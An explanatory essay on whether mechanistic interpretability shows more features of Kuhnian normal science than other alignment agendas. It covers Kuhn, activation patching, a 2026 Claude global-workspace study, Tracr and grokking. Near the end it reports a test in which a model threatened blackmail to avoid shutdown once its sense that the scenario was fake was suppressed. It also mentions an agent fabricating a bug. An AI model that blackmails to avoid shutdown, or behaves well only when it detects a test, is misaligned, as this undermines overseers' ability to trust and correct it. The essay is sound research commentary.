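# Why interpretability shows more features of normal science than other alignment agendas

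## What normal science is, and the claim about interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability ("interpretability" for short) research explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. A neural network consists of many simple numerical units joined by connections. Training on data, rather than a programmer, sets the strength of each connection, so nobody knows in advance how a trained network does what it does. Interpretability is one of several research agendas within AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and to detect when they do not.

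People in and around alignment often say that interpretability looks more like an ordinary science than other alignment agendas do. Its researchers share many tools and problems and build on one another's results, while researchers elsewhere in alignment still disagree about what the problem is. The terms of this comparison come from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, whose book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) introduced the idea of "normal science" and popularised the word "paradigm". Alignment researchers use his terms loosely, and whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what they mean by them.

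### Kuhn's account

Kuhn defines normal science as research based on past achievements that a particular community accepts, for a time, as the foundation for its further work. Newton's *Principia* and Lavoisier's *Chemistry* were two such achievements. Each was striking enough to draw a lasting group of people away from competing approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Kuhn called these achievements paradigms, but he also used the word in many other ways (a sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two uses). In a postscript to the second edition, he distinguished two meanings. This report uses the broad one, in which a paradigm is the concepts, methods, model solutions and standards that a research community shares. He renamed the narrow one "exemplar", meaning a solved problem that newcomers learn from and imitate.

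A field is preparadigmatic when it has no agreed problems, methods or standards yet. Kuhn's best-known case is the study of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of the subject as there were important experimenters. Although most of them read each other's work, their theories had only a family resemblance. Some took attraction and the production of charge by friction as the basic phenomena, explained repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction as long as they could. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic and had just as much trouble with conduction. Those who began from conduction thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through bodies, but could not explain a number of the attractions and repulsions. Without agreement on which facts mattered, people also left out facts that later proved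 important. Almost no early author mentions that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce looked mechanical.

Several electricians who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it. Their efforts led in the early 1740s to the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge, which at least two investigators developed independently. Benjamin Franklin tried to explain the jar almost from the start of his electrical work, and his success was the most effective argument for his theory. Electricians adopted the theory even though it failed to explain one known effect, the mutual repulsion of two negatively charged bodies.

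The main benefit was that electricians no longer had to argue about first principles. They could pick a few phenomena, build special equipment and measure. Earlier workers who weighed electrical forces with pan balances had found no simple regularity. Coulomb found one, using an apparatus whose design depended on the assumption that particles of electric fluid act on each other at a distance. Electricians still disagreed about some things, such as Robert Symmer's 1759 proposal that there were two electric fluids instead of one. They took sides for years, but soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two theories, and both sides continued their research. Kuhn dates the change in the field to somewhere between 1740 and 1780. Afterwards electricians increasingly wrote articles for each other instead of books for the educated public.

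Kuhn calls the problems of this later period puzzles. A puzzle is a research problem that the paradigm implies is solvable and whose solution peers can recognise. Fitting together jigsaw pieces taken at random from two different boxes is a problem but not a puzzle, since there may be no way to do it. A puzzle also needs rules about what counts as a solution. Someone who builds an instrument to measure the wavelength of light has to show, from accepted optical theory, that the numbers it produces are wavelengths. Otherwise colleagues may well decide that the builder has measured nothing. When a researcher fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues usually blame the researcher, not the theory.

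Researchers learn what a puzzle and its solution look like from exemplars, and Kuhn thinks a general law is nearly empty without them. Newton's second law, f = ma, becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²) for a falling body and mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²) for a simple pendulum. A student who has memorised only f = ma cannot get to either equation. By working through examples, the student learns to see a new situation as another case of the same law and to write down the version that fits. Working scientists do much the same. Huygens analysed a solid pendulum by imagining it as a collection of Galileo's idealised pendulums, and Daniel Bernoulli then treated water flowing out of a hole like Huygens's pendulum.

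An anomaly is a result the paradigm cannot account for. Many suspected anomalies turn out to be puzzles that just take a long time to solve. Eighteenth-century scientists repeatedly failed to derive the moon's motion from Newton's laws, and some wanted to alter the law of gravitation, until in 1750 one of them worked out how to apply the existing law. But sometimes the failures accumulate. Astronomers before Copernicus could always repair any one error in Ptolemy's system, but over the centuries the system grew complicated far faster than it grew accurate, and a repair in one place tended to produce an error in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes a paradigm's function as supplying puzzles and the tools to solve them, and a crisis as a loss of confidence that the paradigm can deal with its most worrying anomalies.

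Kuhn's original text reads as though a field passes from having no paradigm to having one. In his postscript, he corrected this, saying that the quarrelling early schools have paradigms too, and that a mature field has a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to solving them and all but guarantees that a clever enough researcher will succeed. He added that a paradigm belongs primarily to a group of practitioners, not to a subject, and that such a group may number a hundred people or fewer. An alignment agenda with a few dozen adherents and its own jargon could easily have a paradigm in this later sense, but it is harder to establish whether it has puzzles.

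### Five markers

Kuhn's description of normal science yields five things to look for in a research agenda:

- Agreed problems. Researchers pick from roughly the same list of open problems and expect them to have solutions.
- Exemplars. There are solved problems that newcomers study and then imitate on new material.
- Shared instruments and standards. People use the same tools, and they agree on what someone must show before a reading from a tool counts as a result.
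- Cumulative results. Later work starts from earlier work instead of starting over. Kuhn calls normal science "a highly cumulative enterprise".
- Recognised anomalies. An anomaly is a violation of what the paradigm led people to expect, so a group without shared expectations can have surprises but hardly a shared anomaly.

This is a working checklist, which Kuhn did not offer as a test. His closest thing to a criterion is a paradigm that can guide the whole group's research. An agenda can have each of the five features to a greater or lesser degree, and can have some without the others.

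Two of the signs of normal science, agreement and cumulative results, are easy to misapply. Researchers can disagree about fundamentals and still be doing normal science if the dispute does not affect their daily work. Chemists in the early nineteenth century argued, at times vehemently, about whether atoms existed, but they shared the laws of combining weights and based their work on them. Cumulative results are too easy to find. Kuhn points out that every school makes progress by its own standards, including theologians and Kantian philosophers. Progress in a mature science is easier to see partly because no rival school disputes it. A series of papers that cite each other is therefore weak evidence of normal science if researchers outside that group think the whole approach is mistaken.

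### Four agendas

Interpretability researchers look for features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, though the exact definition is disputed. A circuit is a small part of the network, including its connections, that carries out an identifiable computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that respond to curves at particular angles. The researchers used the connection strengths to trace how the network builds these curve detectors from simpler line and curve detectors, and how later units use them to detect circles and spirals.

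Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals and optimisation are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, did much to start it. A typical question is how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. The answers are usually definitions, theorems and arguments that don't involve any particular AI system.

Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot judge unaided. In iterated amplification, one such method proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to AI assistants. A new system then learns to imitate the person and assistants working together, and becomes the assistant for the next round.

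Evaluations test what AI systems can do or tend to do by scoring their behaviour, which doesn't require looking inside the network. An evaluator might give a model a series of programming tasks and count how many it completes, or put it in a situation where it would benefit from lying and record how often it lies.

### Where the claim comes from

The comparison with Kuhn first appeared in the interpretability literature as a complaint. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that his description of preparadigmatic fields felt "eerily reminiscent of interpretability today". They saw no consensus on what to study, which methods to use, or how to evaluate results, and they quoted the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow, who doubted that interpretability had the right definitions. Researchers borrowed evaluation standards from the neighbouring fields they came from, so those with a deep learning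 background wanted benchmarks for interpretability methods, and those who had studied human–computer interaction wanted trials with users. Researchers also disagreed about whether networks contain meaningful features. Many thought it nearly trivial that they do, while many others suspected that past examples were mistakes.

In terms of the checklist, agreed problems and shared standards were both missing. (Olah and colleagues use "extraordinary science" for any field without a paradigm, whether it never had one or lost it. Kuhn keeps the phrase for the aftermath of a failed paradigm, although he does note that research in a crisis comes to resemble the competition between early schools.)

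Their remedy was to study a network as a biologist studies an organism and to make falsifiable claims about it. Claims about a whole network are hard to state precisely and harder to establish, so they proposed starting with circuits. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its connections. The drawback is that a true statement about a dozen features is much narrower than a statement about what the model will do. They hoped that research could eventually break the larger statements down into smaller ones, and that circuits might then serve as "a kind of epistemic foundation for interpretability". They called their three main claims speculative and said they had only anecdotal evidence that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

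By 2022 some people interested in alignment were calling interpretability paradigmatic. One classification from an online exchange that year listed work on neural networks' internals as paradigmatic, along with research on biased datasets and on generalisation, and listed agent foundations and iterated amplification as preparadigmatic. It was quick, offered as a question and without criteria, and a reply attributed the difference to machine learning researchers' backing for the first group. It is weak evidence about the field, but it does show how the reputation of circuits research had changed. Its example of paradigmatic interpretability was Olah's work on circuits, which he and his co-authors had presented in 2020 as a possible way out of a preparadigmatic state. The 2020 and 2022 judgements could both be right, because the first concerned interpretability as a whole, with its benchmarks,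 user studies and visualisations, and the second concerned a narrower programme within it. The interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey has since gone further and denied that the field was ever preparadigmatic.

A more careful version of the claim appeared in a 2024 forum comment by someone who, on the whole, thought alignment researchers overrate Kuhn. The commenter argued that until recently there were no capable artificial agents to study, so nobody could develop testable theories of agency or alignment. Somewhat capable AI systems did exist, and that was enough for interpretability to get started, so Kuhn's account applies better to interpretability than to other areas of alignment or to alignment as a whole. This argument at least offers a cause, the availability of systems to experiment on, and it makes a testable prediction. If the other agendas were held back by a lack of capable systems,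 they should start to look more like normal science as such systems become common. Evaluations and scalable oversight would probably change first, since researchers in both work directly with existing models.

### Whether Kuhn is the right guide

The same sceptic doubted whether Kuhn should be applied to alignment at all. Kuhn supported his scheme with historical cases, mostly from physics and chemistry. The sceptic asked for a study that defined "paradigm" and "normal science" in measurable terms and then tested them on the decades since the 1960s, but knew of none. Without agreed measures, one person can call an agenda preparadigmatic and another can call it paradigmatic, with no way to settle the disagreement. The five markers only partly solve this problem, because each still requires judgement.

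A different objection is that alignment, unlike physics, aims to build something. Physicists without a shared paradigm may disagree about what an explanation is or what would count as progress. Alignment researchers agree much more about the goal, an advanced AI system that is good for people, and are confused about how to reach it. This objection has some merit, but it probably overstates the agreement. Researchers who all want safe AI can still disagree about whether a given theorem or experiment brings it closer, which is the kind of disagreement about progress that Kuhn describes.

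Alignment researchers disagree about how a paradigm wins. Common advice is that people in a preparadigmatic field should spend much of their effort explaining how they frame the problem, so that a common view can form. A rival reading of Kuhn is that paradigms win by solving problems that their competitors also consider important, rather than by explanation. On this reading, a researcher who wants to found a paradigm should find out what people with other approaches consider important and then solve some of it. Kuhn's text mostly supports the second reading. He writes that paradigms gain their status by doing better than their competitors on a few problems that practitioners have come to see as acute, and Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar fits this description. But Kuhn also denies that problem-solving is the only basis for choosing a paradigm, and his history includes people whom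 nothing persuaded, such as the French electrician Nollet, who by Franklin's account lived to see himself almost the last of his sect.

On the second reading, interpretability has to pass a harder test than the checklist. Its researchers could share problems, tools and standards and still not have solved anything that people in agent foundations or scalable oversight had been stuck on. Interpretability would then be a flourishing school, but it might not be the paradigm for anything wider.

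Kuhn himself gives the strongest reason not to treat being a normal science as a mark of merit. He says that puzzles need not be important, and that the really pressing problems, such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace, are often not puzzles because they may have no solution. A paradigm can even cut a community off from problems that matter to society, if nobody can state them using the paradigm's terms and tools. Kuhn thinks this is one reason normal science moves so fast, since its practitioners work on problems that only their own lack of ingenuity should keep them from solving. Engineers and many doctors, by contrast, have to take on problems because someone urgently needs a solution, whatever tools they have. The narrow focus of normal science also lets scientists study a small part of nature in a depth they would otherwise never reach, and Kuhn thinks some of what they learn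 always proves permanent.

Like engineers, alignment researchers did not choose their problem for being solvable, and controlling advanced AI may not be. An agenda within alignment could acquire all five markers by gradually replacing that problem with a related one whose solutions can be checked. The researchers involved might not notice, because their work would seem to be going well. The markers therefore cannot show that an agenda is useful, and an agenda that lacks them may still be aimed at the right problem.

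## Whether full access to the network explains the difference

One explanation for interpretability's reputation for resembling normal science is that researchers have full access to the networks they study. A trained network is a computer file, and anyone who has it can read every number in it, run it as often as they like under identical conditions, and change any part to see what happens. Researchers who can check a claim within hours should find it easier to agree on which claims are true, and later work could then build on those claims.

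### Olah's comparison with neuroscience

*Zoom In*'s first author, Chris Olah, made this case in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay on why his job is much easier than a neuroscientist's. He admits he knows little about neuroscience, but most of the advantages he lists are facts about software.

Neuroscientists can record from only some of an animal's neurons, have limited control over which ones, and can present only so many stimuli. In an artificial network, researchers can record every activation (the number a unit has for a given input) for as many inputs as they like. Olah says it isn't unusual to use recordings of every unit's response to millions of inputs. The recordings contain no noise, the units don't fatigue, and a researcher who forgot to record something can return to the same units the next day.

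Interpretability researchers also know every connection in the network. Mapping which neurons in a brain connect to which is a major project in neuroscience, and even a finished map would not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. An artificial network's file stores these strengths, called weights. Olah thinks that someone willing to look can read algorithms directly off the weights.

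Image-recognition networks also have relatively few distinct units to study, because they reuse the same weights at every location in an image. The curve detector for one corner, for example, is a copy of the curve detector for the centre. Olah estimates that this often cuts the number of distinct units in the early stages of processing by a factor of 10,000 or more. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, while the comparable part of InceptionV1 has about 1,000 distinct units by a generous count, few enough for researchers to study every one.

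It is harder to separate what a unit responds to from what merely appears alongside it. A unit that is active whenever a photograph contains a dog's head might detect the whole head, one ear, or the way the fur parts. To find out, researchers start with random noise and repeatedly adjust it to make the unit more active. Anything in the resulting picture is there because it raised the activation, so a picture of nothing but an eye suggests that the unit mostly detects eyes. Olah cautions that the extra constraints researchers place on these pictures can also affect what appears. Neuroscientists have tried something similar by optimising images for an artificial network that predicts a real neuron's activity, but those images may contain things that activate the network without affecting the neuron.

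Neuroscientists can use light to silence neurons or make them fire, a technique called optogenetics. Interpretability researchers can set any unit to any value and edit single connections. In one of Olah's examples, researchers removed trees and windows from an image generator's pictures by switching off some of its units. In another, they blinded a game-playing agent to one kind of enemy and left its other skills intact. A third group rewrote a large part of a network from scratch and inserted it into the original.

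The advantage most relevant to normal science is that everyone can study the same network. In neuroscience, no two animals have the same neurons, and even the team that finds an interesting neuron soon loses it, because probes have to come out, animals die and neurons change. Olah and his collaborators all know that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 is a car detector, and he can recognize by sight which units a colleague elsewhere has used. He describes thousands of such units as footholds that make the rest of the network much easier to explore.

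Of the five markers, full access to the network helps most with cumulative results, because a second laboratory can start with the units that the first one identified. It also makes instruments easy to share. It helps much less with agreement on problems, because researchers who can inspect every number in the network can still disagree about which questions to ask.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is one of the main ways researchers use their access to a network to gather evidence about it. They replace an internal value from one run of the network with the corresponding value from another run and measure how the output changes. They use it mostly on language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. For example, a researcher might use it to find which parts of a language model carry the information about which country a question concerns.

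1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". Call the first one clean and the second one corrupted. They should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one matches a position in the other.
2. Choose a measure of the output, such as the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome".
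3. Run the clean prompt, record the measure and save the activations.
4. Run the corrupted prompt and record the measure.
5. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with its saved value from the clean run. Let the rest of the network compute as usual, and record the measure a third time.

The normalised effect is the fraction of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes:

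(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the measure is 3.0 on the clean run, −1.0 on the corrupted run and 1.0 on the patched run, the effect is (1.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 2.0 / 4.0 = 0.5. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean result.

An effect of 0.5 does not mean that a component accounts for half of the result. If two components each carry enough information to produce "Paris", patching either one alone could give an effect near 1, so the two effects would add up to nearly 2. If the model needs both, patching either one alone could give an effect near 0. The results also depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. Replacing France with Italy picks out components that carry the country's identity, but misses those that register that the question is about a capital, because they behave alike in both runs. Researchers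 therefore have to use judgement before they measure anything, although the arithmetic afterwards leaves little room for disagreement.

The method takes a lot of computation in large models. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which are components that move information between positions in the text. Patching all 144 heads one at a time takes 144 runs for each pair of prompts, in addition to the clean and corrupted runs. A hundred pairs require 14,400 patched runs, and patching each head at each of ten positions separately raises that to 144,000.

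Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate patching with less computation. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an activation changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient from the corrupted run by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations estimates the effect of a patch. Suppose a component's activation is a single number, 0.7 in the clean run and 0.2 in the corrupted run, and the gradient is 3. The estimated change in the output is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. In the example above the real change was 2.0, so the estimated effect would be 0.375 instead of 0.5. The error arises because the network's response is not linear, and it can be large when the two activations are far apart. The method can estimate the effect of every head with only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together. Neuroscientists have no close counterpart to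 either method, since nobody can save the full state of a brain and later restore one part of it.

### Reading and altering a large model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) used the same kind of access on much larger models. It studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, and checked key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Its question came from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that many specialised brain processes run unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can read. The paper took no position on whether Claude has experiences. It looked for internal representations that the model could put into words, then tested whether the model also relies on them for reasoning.

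At each position in a text, a language model maintains a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The team measured how a small change to this list partway through the network affects the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and the result is one matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer. Averaging shows what an activation generally disposes the model to say, rather than only what it does in a single prompt. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's own final scoring step produces a ranked list of words. The team call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of derivatives.

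They can also use it to exchange one concept for another. They measure how much of each word's direction the residual stream contains, then swap the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider", but it appeared in the lens at intermediate layers. When the team swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

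Across 50 prompts that need a hidden intermediate step like this, the swap produced the intended new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5. The direction for "ant" might already have contained some of the direction for "6", so the swap could have supplied the answer directly without changing the intermediate step. To check, the team compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself. The intermediate swap took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17 percent, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves the number of legs.

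The team also tested whether the directions the lens finds matter more than the rest of the activation. For 90 prompts, they measured the model's representation of the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part the lens can describe and a remainder. The first part made up only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when the team held the relevant word directions at their original values, so most of its effect had also passed through those directions.

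Some behaviour did not depend on these representations. The team gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The team found the same split across eight passages. This result is more interesting than a successful swap alone because it separates two uses of the same information that look alike from the outside.

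The swaps were less reliable in a broader test, where the team applied the same edit to several questions. Swapping "France" for "China" correctly changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 swaps worked, and doubling the strength of the edit raised that to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. The team could not tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the supposed workspace or represents them in a way that doesn't correspond to single words.

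They then used the account to predict the effect of a new kind of training. If the model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it on what it would say when interrupted should also change what it does when nobody interrupts. The team trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted, then tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the team suppressed 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. On a second benchmark, the same kind of suppression reversed only part of the improvement. Such a test would be hard to attempt on any system whose internals researchers could not both read and edit.

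### Fast feedback and Wentworth's forecast

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond to the study, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of workspace theory that inspired it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the swap an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists".

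Their commentary also shows how fast this research can move. In a first draft, from around the start of June 2026, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had demonstrated ignition, the abrupt, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace that they observe in brains. They proposed testing for it with inputs of graded strength. The paper that appeared in July contains a similar experiment. The team blended the inputs for two countries in varying proportions, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activation followed the blend smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it settled near one country or the other and switched sharply between them.

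John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on agent foundations, had earlier based a prediction on this kind of speed. In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he wrote that interpretability researchers have "a very strong feedback loop in place". His own experience was similar. A computational experiment took him a few days, or a couple of weeks at most, while each round of theory took far longer and theory took up most of his time.

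Wentworth thought he and two other theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had converged by early 2022 on roughly the same problem, which is how the high-level concepts in a mind correspond to structure in the world. He calls this problem abstraction. He believed interpretability researchers were approaching it experimentally, although many had not yet accepted that they needed a mathematical account of structures in the world as well as in the network. He expected them to accept this fairly quickly because of their feedback loop. He gave a 40% chance that alignment as a whole would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks within one to two years. If it did, interpretability would supply the experiments for a new paradigm, and theorists would work out what the contents of a network should be translated into.

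The two years ran out at the end of 2024. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) does not assess the forecast, but it suggests that the forecast did not come true. He describes research in which people train various networks on data from real physical systems, examine how each network represents those systems, and look for what the representations have in common. This is close to the work he had expected the field to converge on, but he writes that most of what is called interpretability is not particularly relevant to it and that the area remains wide open. Scalable oversight and evaluations have also continued as separate agendas.

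Wentworth judges relevance by his own theory, so he isn't neutral, and interpretability researchers could have converged on something else. A 40% forecast also means that failure was more likely than success. Still, the outcome counts against his inference that fast feedback leads to agreement on how to frame the problem. An experiment that swaps "spider" for "ant" can quickly show whether one representation affects one answer, but not whether interpretability needs a mathematical theory of abstraction. Researchers with fast feedback get better at whatever the feedback measures, which may not resolve their disagreements about the larger problem.

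### Access without agreement

Access also cannot by itself explain why the field's reputation changed between 2020 and 2022, because access did not change in that period. Everything on Olah's list was already true in 2020, when he and his colleagues described interpretability as preparadigmatic. Researchers in the 1980s could also read every weight in their networks. Those who wanted benchmarks and those who wanted user studies disagreed even though both could inspect the same networks.

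Someone who thinks access explains the difference could reply that it takes time to exploit. Olah's essay supports this, since he urges researchers to exploit the advantages "as ruthlessly as possible", which suggests that they had not yet fully done so. But then the explanation must also include who built the tools and why others adopted them, because access made the tools possible but did not determine which ones people would build, or when. Access is also not unique to interpretability. Someone who runs a scalable oversight experiment or an evaluation on a freely downloadable model has the same file as an interpretability researcher, but can run the whole study without looking inside it.

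Neuroscience offers a further reason for doubt. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing neuroscientists' standard analysis methods on artificial networks because researchers can observe and manipulate these perfectly. When an explanation of brain activity does not quite fit, a neuroscientist can blame input from an unrecorded region or a change in the animal's state. Researchers studying an artificial network have neither excuse, yet they still struggle to explain how it works. Lindsay concludes that "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck", and that the tools of analysis may be inadequate too.

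Lindsay gives the example of neurons that respond strongly and specifically to one thing, which neuroscientists assumed for decades were important for processing it. Studies of artificial networks found that this selectivity matters much less for performance than the attention it gets in neuroscience would suggest, and that strong selectivity can even go with worse performance. So a unit that responds to cars may or may not matter for recognising them, and researchers have to intervene on it as well as record its activity to find out.

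Lindsay also warns that it is easy to find stories in complicated systems, and that a feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether a story is true. Lindsay suggests deriving a prediction from each explanation and testing it on the network. Full access makes such tests easy to run, which is an advantage over neuroscience. But this approach works only if people can agree on what sort of explanation they want, and Lindsay says that neuroscientists rarely make this explicit.

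Gurnee and colleagues had full access to Claude's network but still could not interpret much of what they saw. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens gives mostly unreadable output. They do not know whether the lens misses content there that the model could put into words, or whether those layers have no such content. Even in the middle layers, some of the top-ranked words make no sense to them. They also cannot predict, for an arbitrary task, whether the model will use the representations the lens picks out. Those representations never account for more than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations.

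The size of modern networks makes this harder. In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah guessed that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. The largest language models then had hundreds of billions. A circuit of that size would make up one two-millionth of a model with 100 billion parameters. Olah was optimistic that researchers could come to understand much larger networks, partly because recurring patterns might let them understand many circuits at once.

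### Who has access

Olah's initial findings came from a network that anyone could download. Anthropic and several other companies let the public use their most capable models but keep the weights private, so outsiders can't record or patch the models' activations. Dehaene and Naccache could propose an experiment on Claude, but they needed Anthropic's researchers to run it.

Anthropic did try to make the work checkable. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), its summary of the study for general readers, says the company published code for the core methods and helped set up a demonstration on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The demonstration is on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of networks. Within days of the study's release, *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) listed the lens as available there for 12 models, including Gemma, Llama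 and GPT-OSS models.

The first attempts at replication gave mixed results. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for the invited commentary. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which may describe the same work, reports replicating the core claims on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. It also reports that the lens seemed to work well with only ten short prompts, instead of the original thousand. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failure on a much older and smaller model. The structure may be weak or absent in small networks, since swaps also worked less often on Haiku 4.5 than on the larger Claude models, but the lens may also be less general than the original study suggests.

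Outsiders can check the method in this way, but they cannot check the findings about Claude, including some of the most relevant to alignment. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never responds with blackmail, but while it reads the emails, the lens lists "fake" and "fictional". When Anthropic's researchers suppressed these and related words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, which suggests that its good behaviour partly depended on recognising a test. A laboratory without the weights cannot repeat this experiment on Sonnet 4.5, and running it on Qwen would give evidence about Qwen, not Claude. An outside researcher interested in Claude is therefore in the position that *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* describes for neuroscientists, who can read about a colleague's interesting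 neuron but cannot study it themselves.

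## Whether checkable answers in small models explain it

Researchers with full access to a network can run almost any experiment on it, but an experiment settles an argument only if people agree on which result would count as right. Some of interpretability's questions, like Kuhn's puzzles, have answers that other researchers can check, which is another possible explanation for the field's reputation.

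Olah and colleagues made an early version of this argument in 2020. They proposed starting with circuits because researchers can disprove a claim about a circuit by editing its weights. They added that if a circuit is small enough, questions about its behaviour become mathematical questions that a person can answer by calculating from the weights.

The researchers tested their claim about curve detectors in seven ways. Images optimised to activate a detector contained curves, and so did the photographs that activated it most. The detectors responded to artificial curves at the expected angles, and when the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector stopped responding as the next started. The weights leading into a detector formed the shape of a curve, and the later units that used it responded to things with curves. Finally, the researchers set all the weights by hand, based on their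 account of how the detectors worked, and the result behaved much like the original. They admitted that a detector might still, on rare occasions, respond to something else, and that they didn't understand many of the smaller weights.

These tests compare an explanation with the network's behaviour, because nobody has the correct explanation to compare it with. Researchers have tried to get ground truth (a correct answer known independently of the method under test), or something close to it, in three ways. They have built networks from known programs, studied tasks so simple that they can work out the whole computation, and trained a known property into a model and asked others to find it.

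### Networks compiled from known programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations that move information between positions in a text become attention heads, and those that work on each position separately become ordinary layers of units. The compiler works out which operations depend on which others and what values each can produce. It then converts each operation into a block of weights and stacks the blocks so that each operation comes after those it depends on.

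One of the example programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve of them encode the input, one indicates whether the current token is an "x", and one holds the running fraction. For the input "xacx", the "x" indicator is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the running fraction is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. If an interpretability method gives a different algorithm for this network, or places the fraction in the wrong location, everyone can see that the result is wrong. Other example programs sort numbers or check whether parentheses balance.

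Lindner and colleagues say that their networks are not necessarily realistic. The compiler reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, whereas trained networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. To approximate superposition, the team trained a compressed version of the residual stream and kept all other weights fixed. The compressed networks dropped features that were unnecessary to the program and made the less important ones overlap, as earlier researchers had observed in simpler models.

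Even after compression, the network implements an algorithm that a person wrote in a language designed for people to read. There is little reason to trust a method on a language model if it fails on such a network, but a method that succeeds may still fail on a network whose algorithm nobody wrote.

### A network that adds on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that a network had learned from data for modular addition. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by some number p. On a clock, p is 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, or 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12).

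The team used p = 113 and trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The dimensions they report imply roughly 226,000 weights. The network soon answered the training pairs perfectly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it rather suddenly learned to answer nearly all the other pairs. This behaviour, which similar networks also show, is called grokking.

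The team found that the network turns numbers into angles. It uses several frequencies k, and at each one the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The computation has four steps:

1. Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the two inputs a and b.
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
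3. For every possible answer c, compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. Add up the results for all the frequencies and choose the c with the highest total.

The score for an answer c is therefore, up to a weight on each term:

score(c) = Σ_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)), with w_k = 2πk/p

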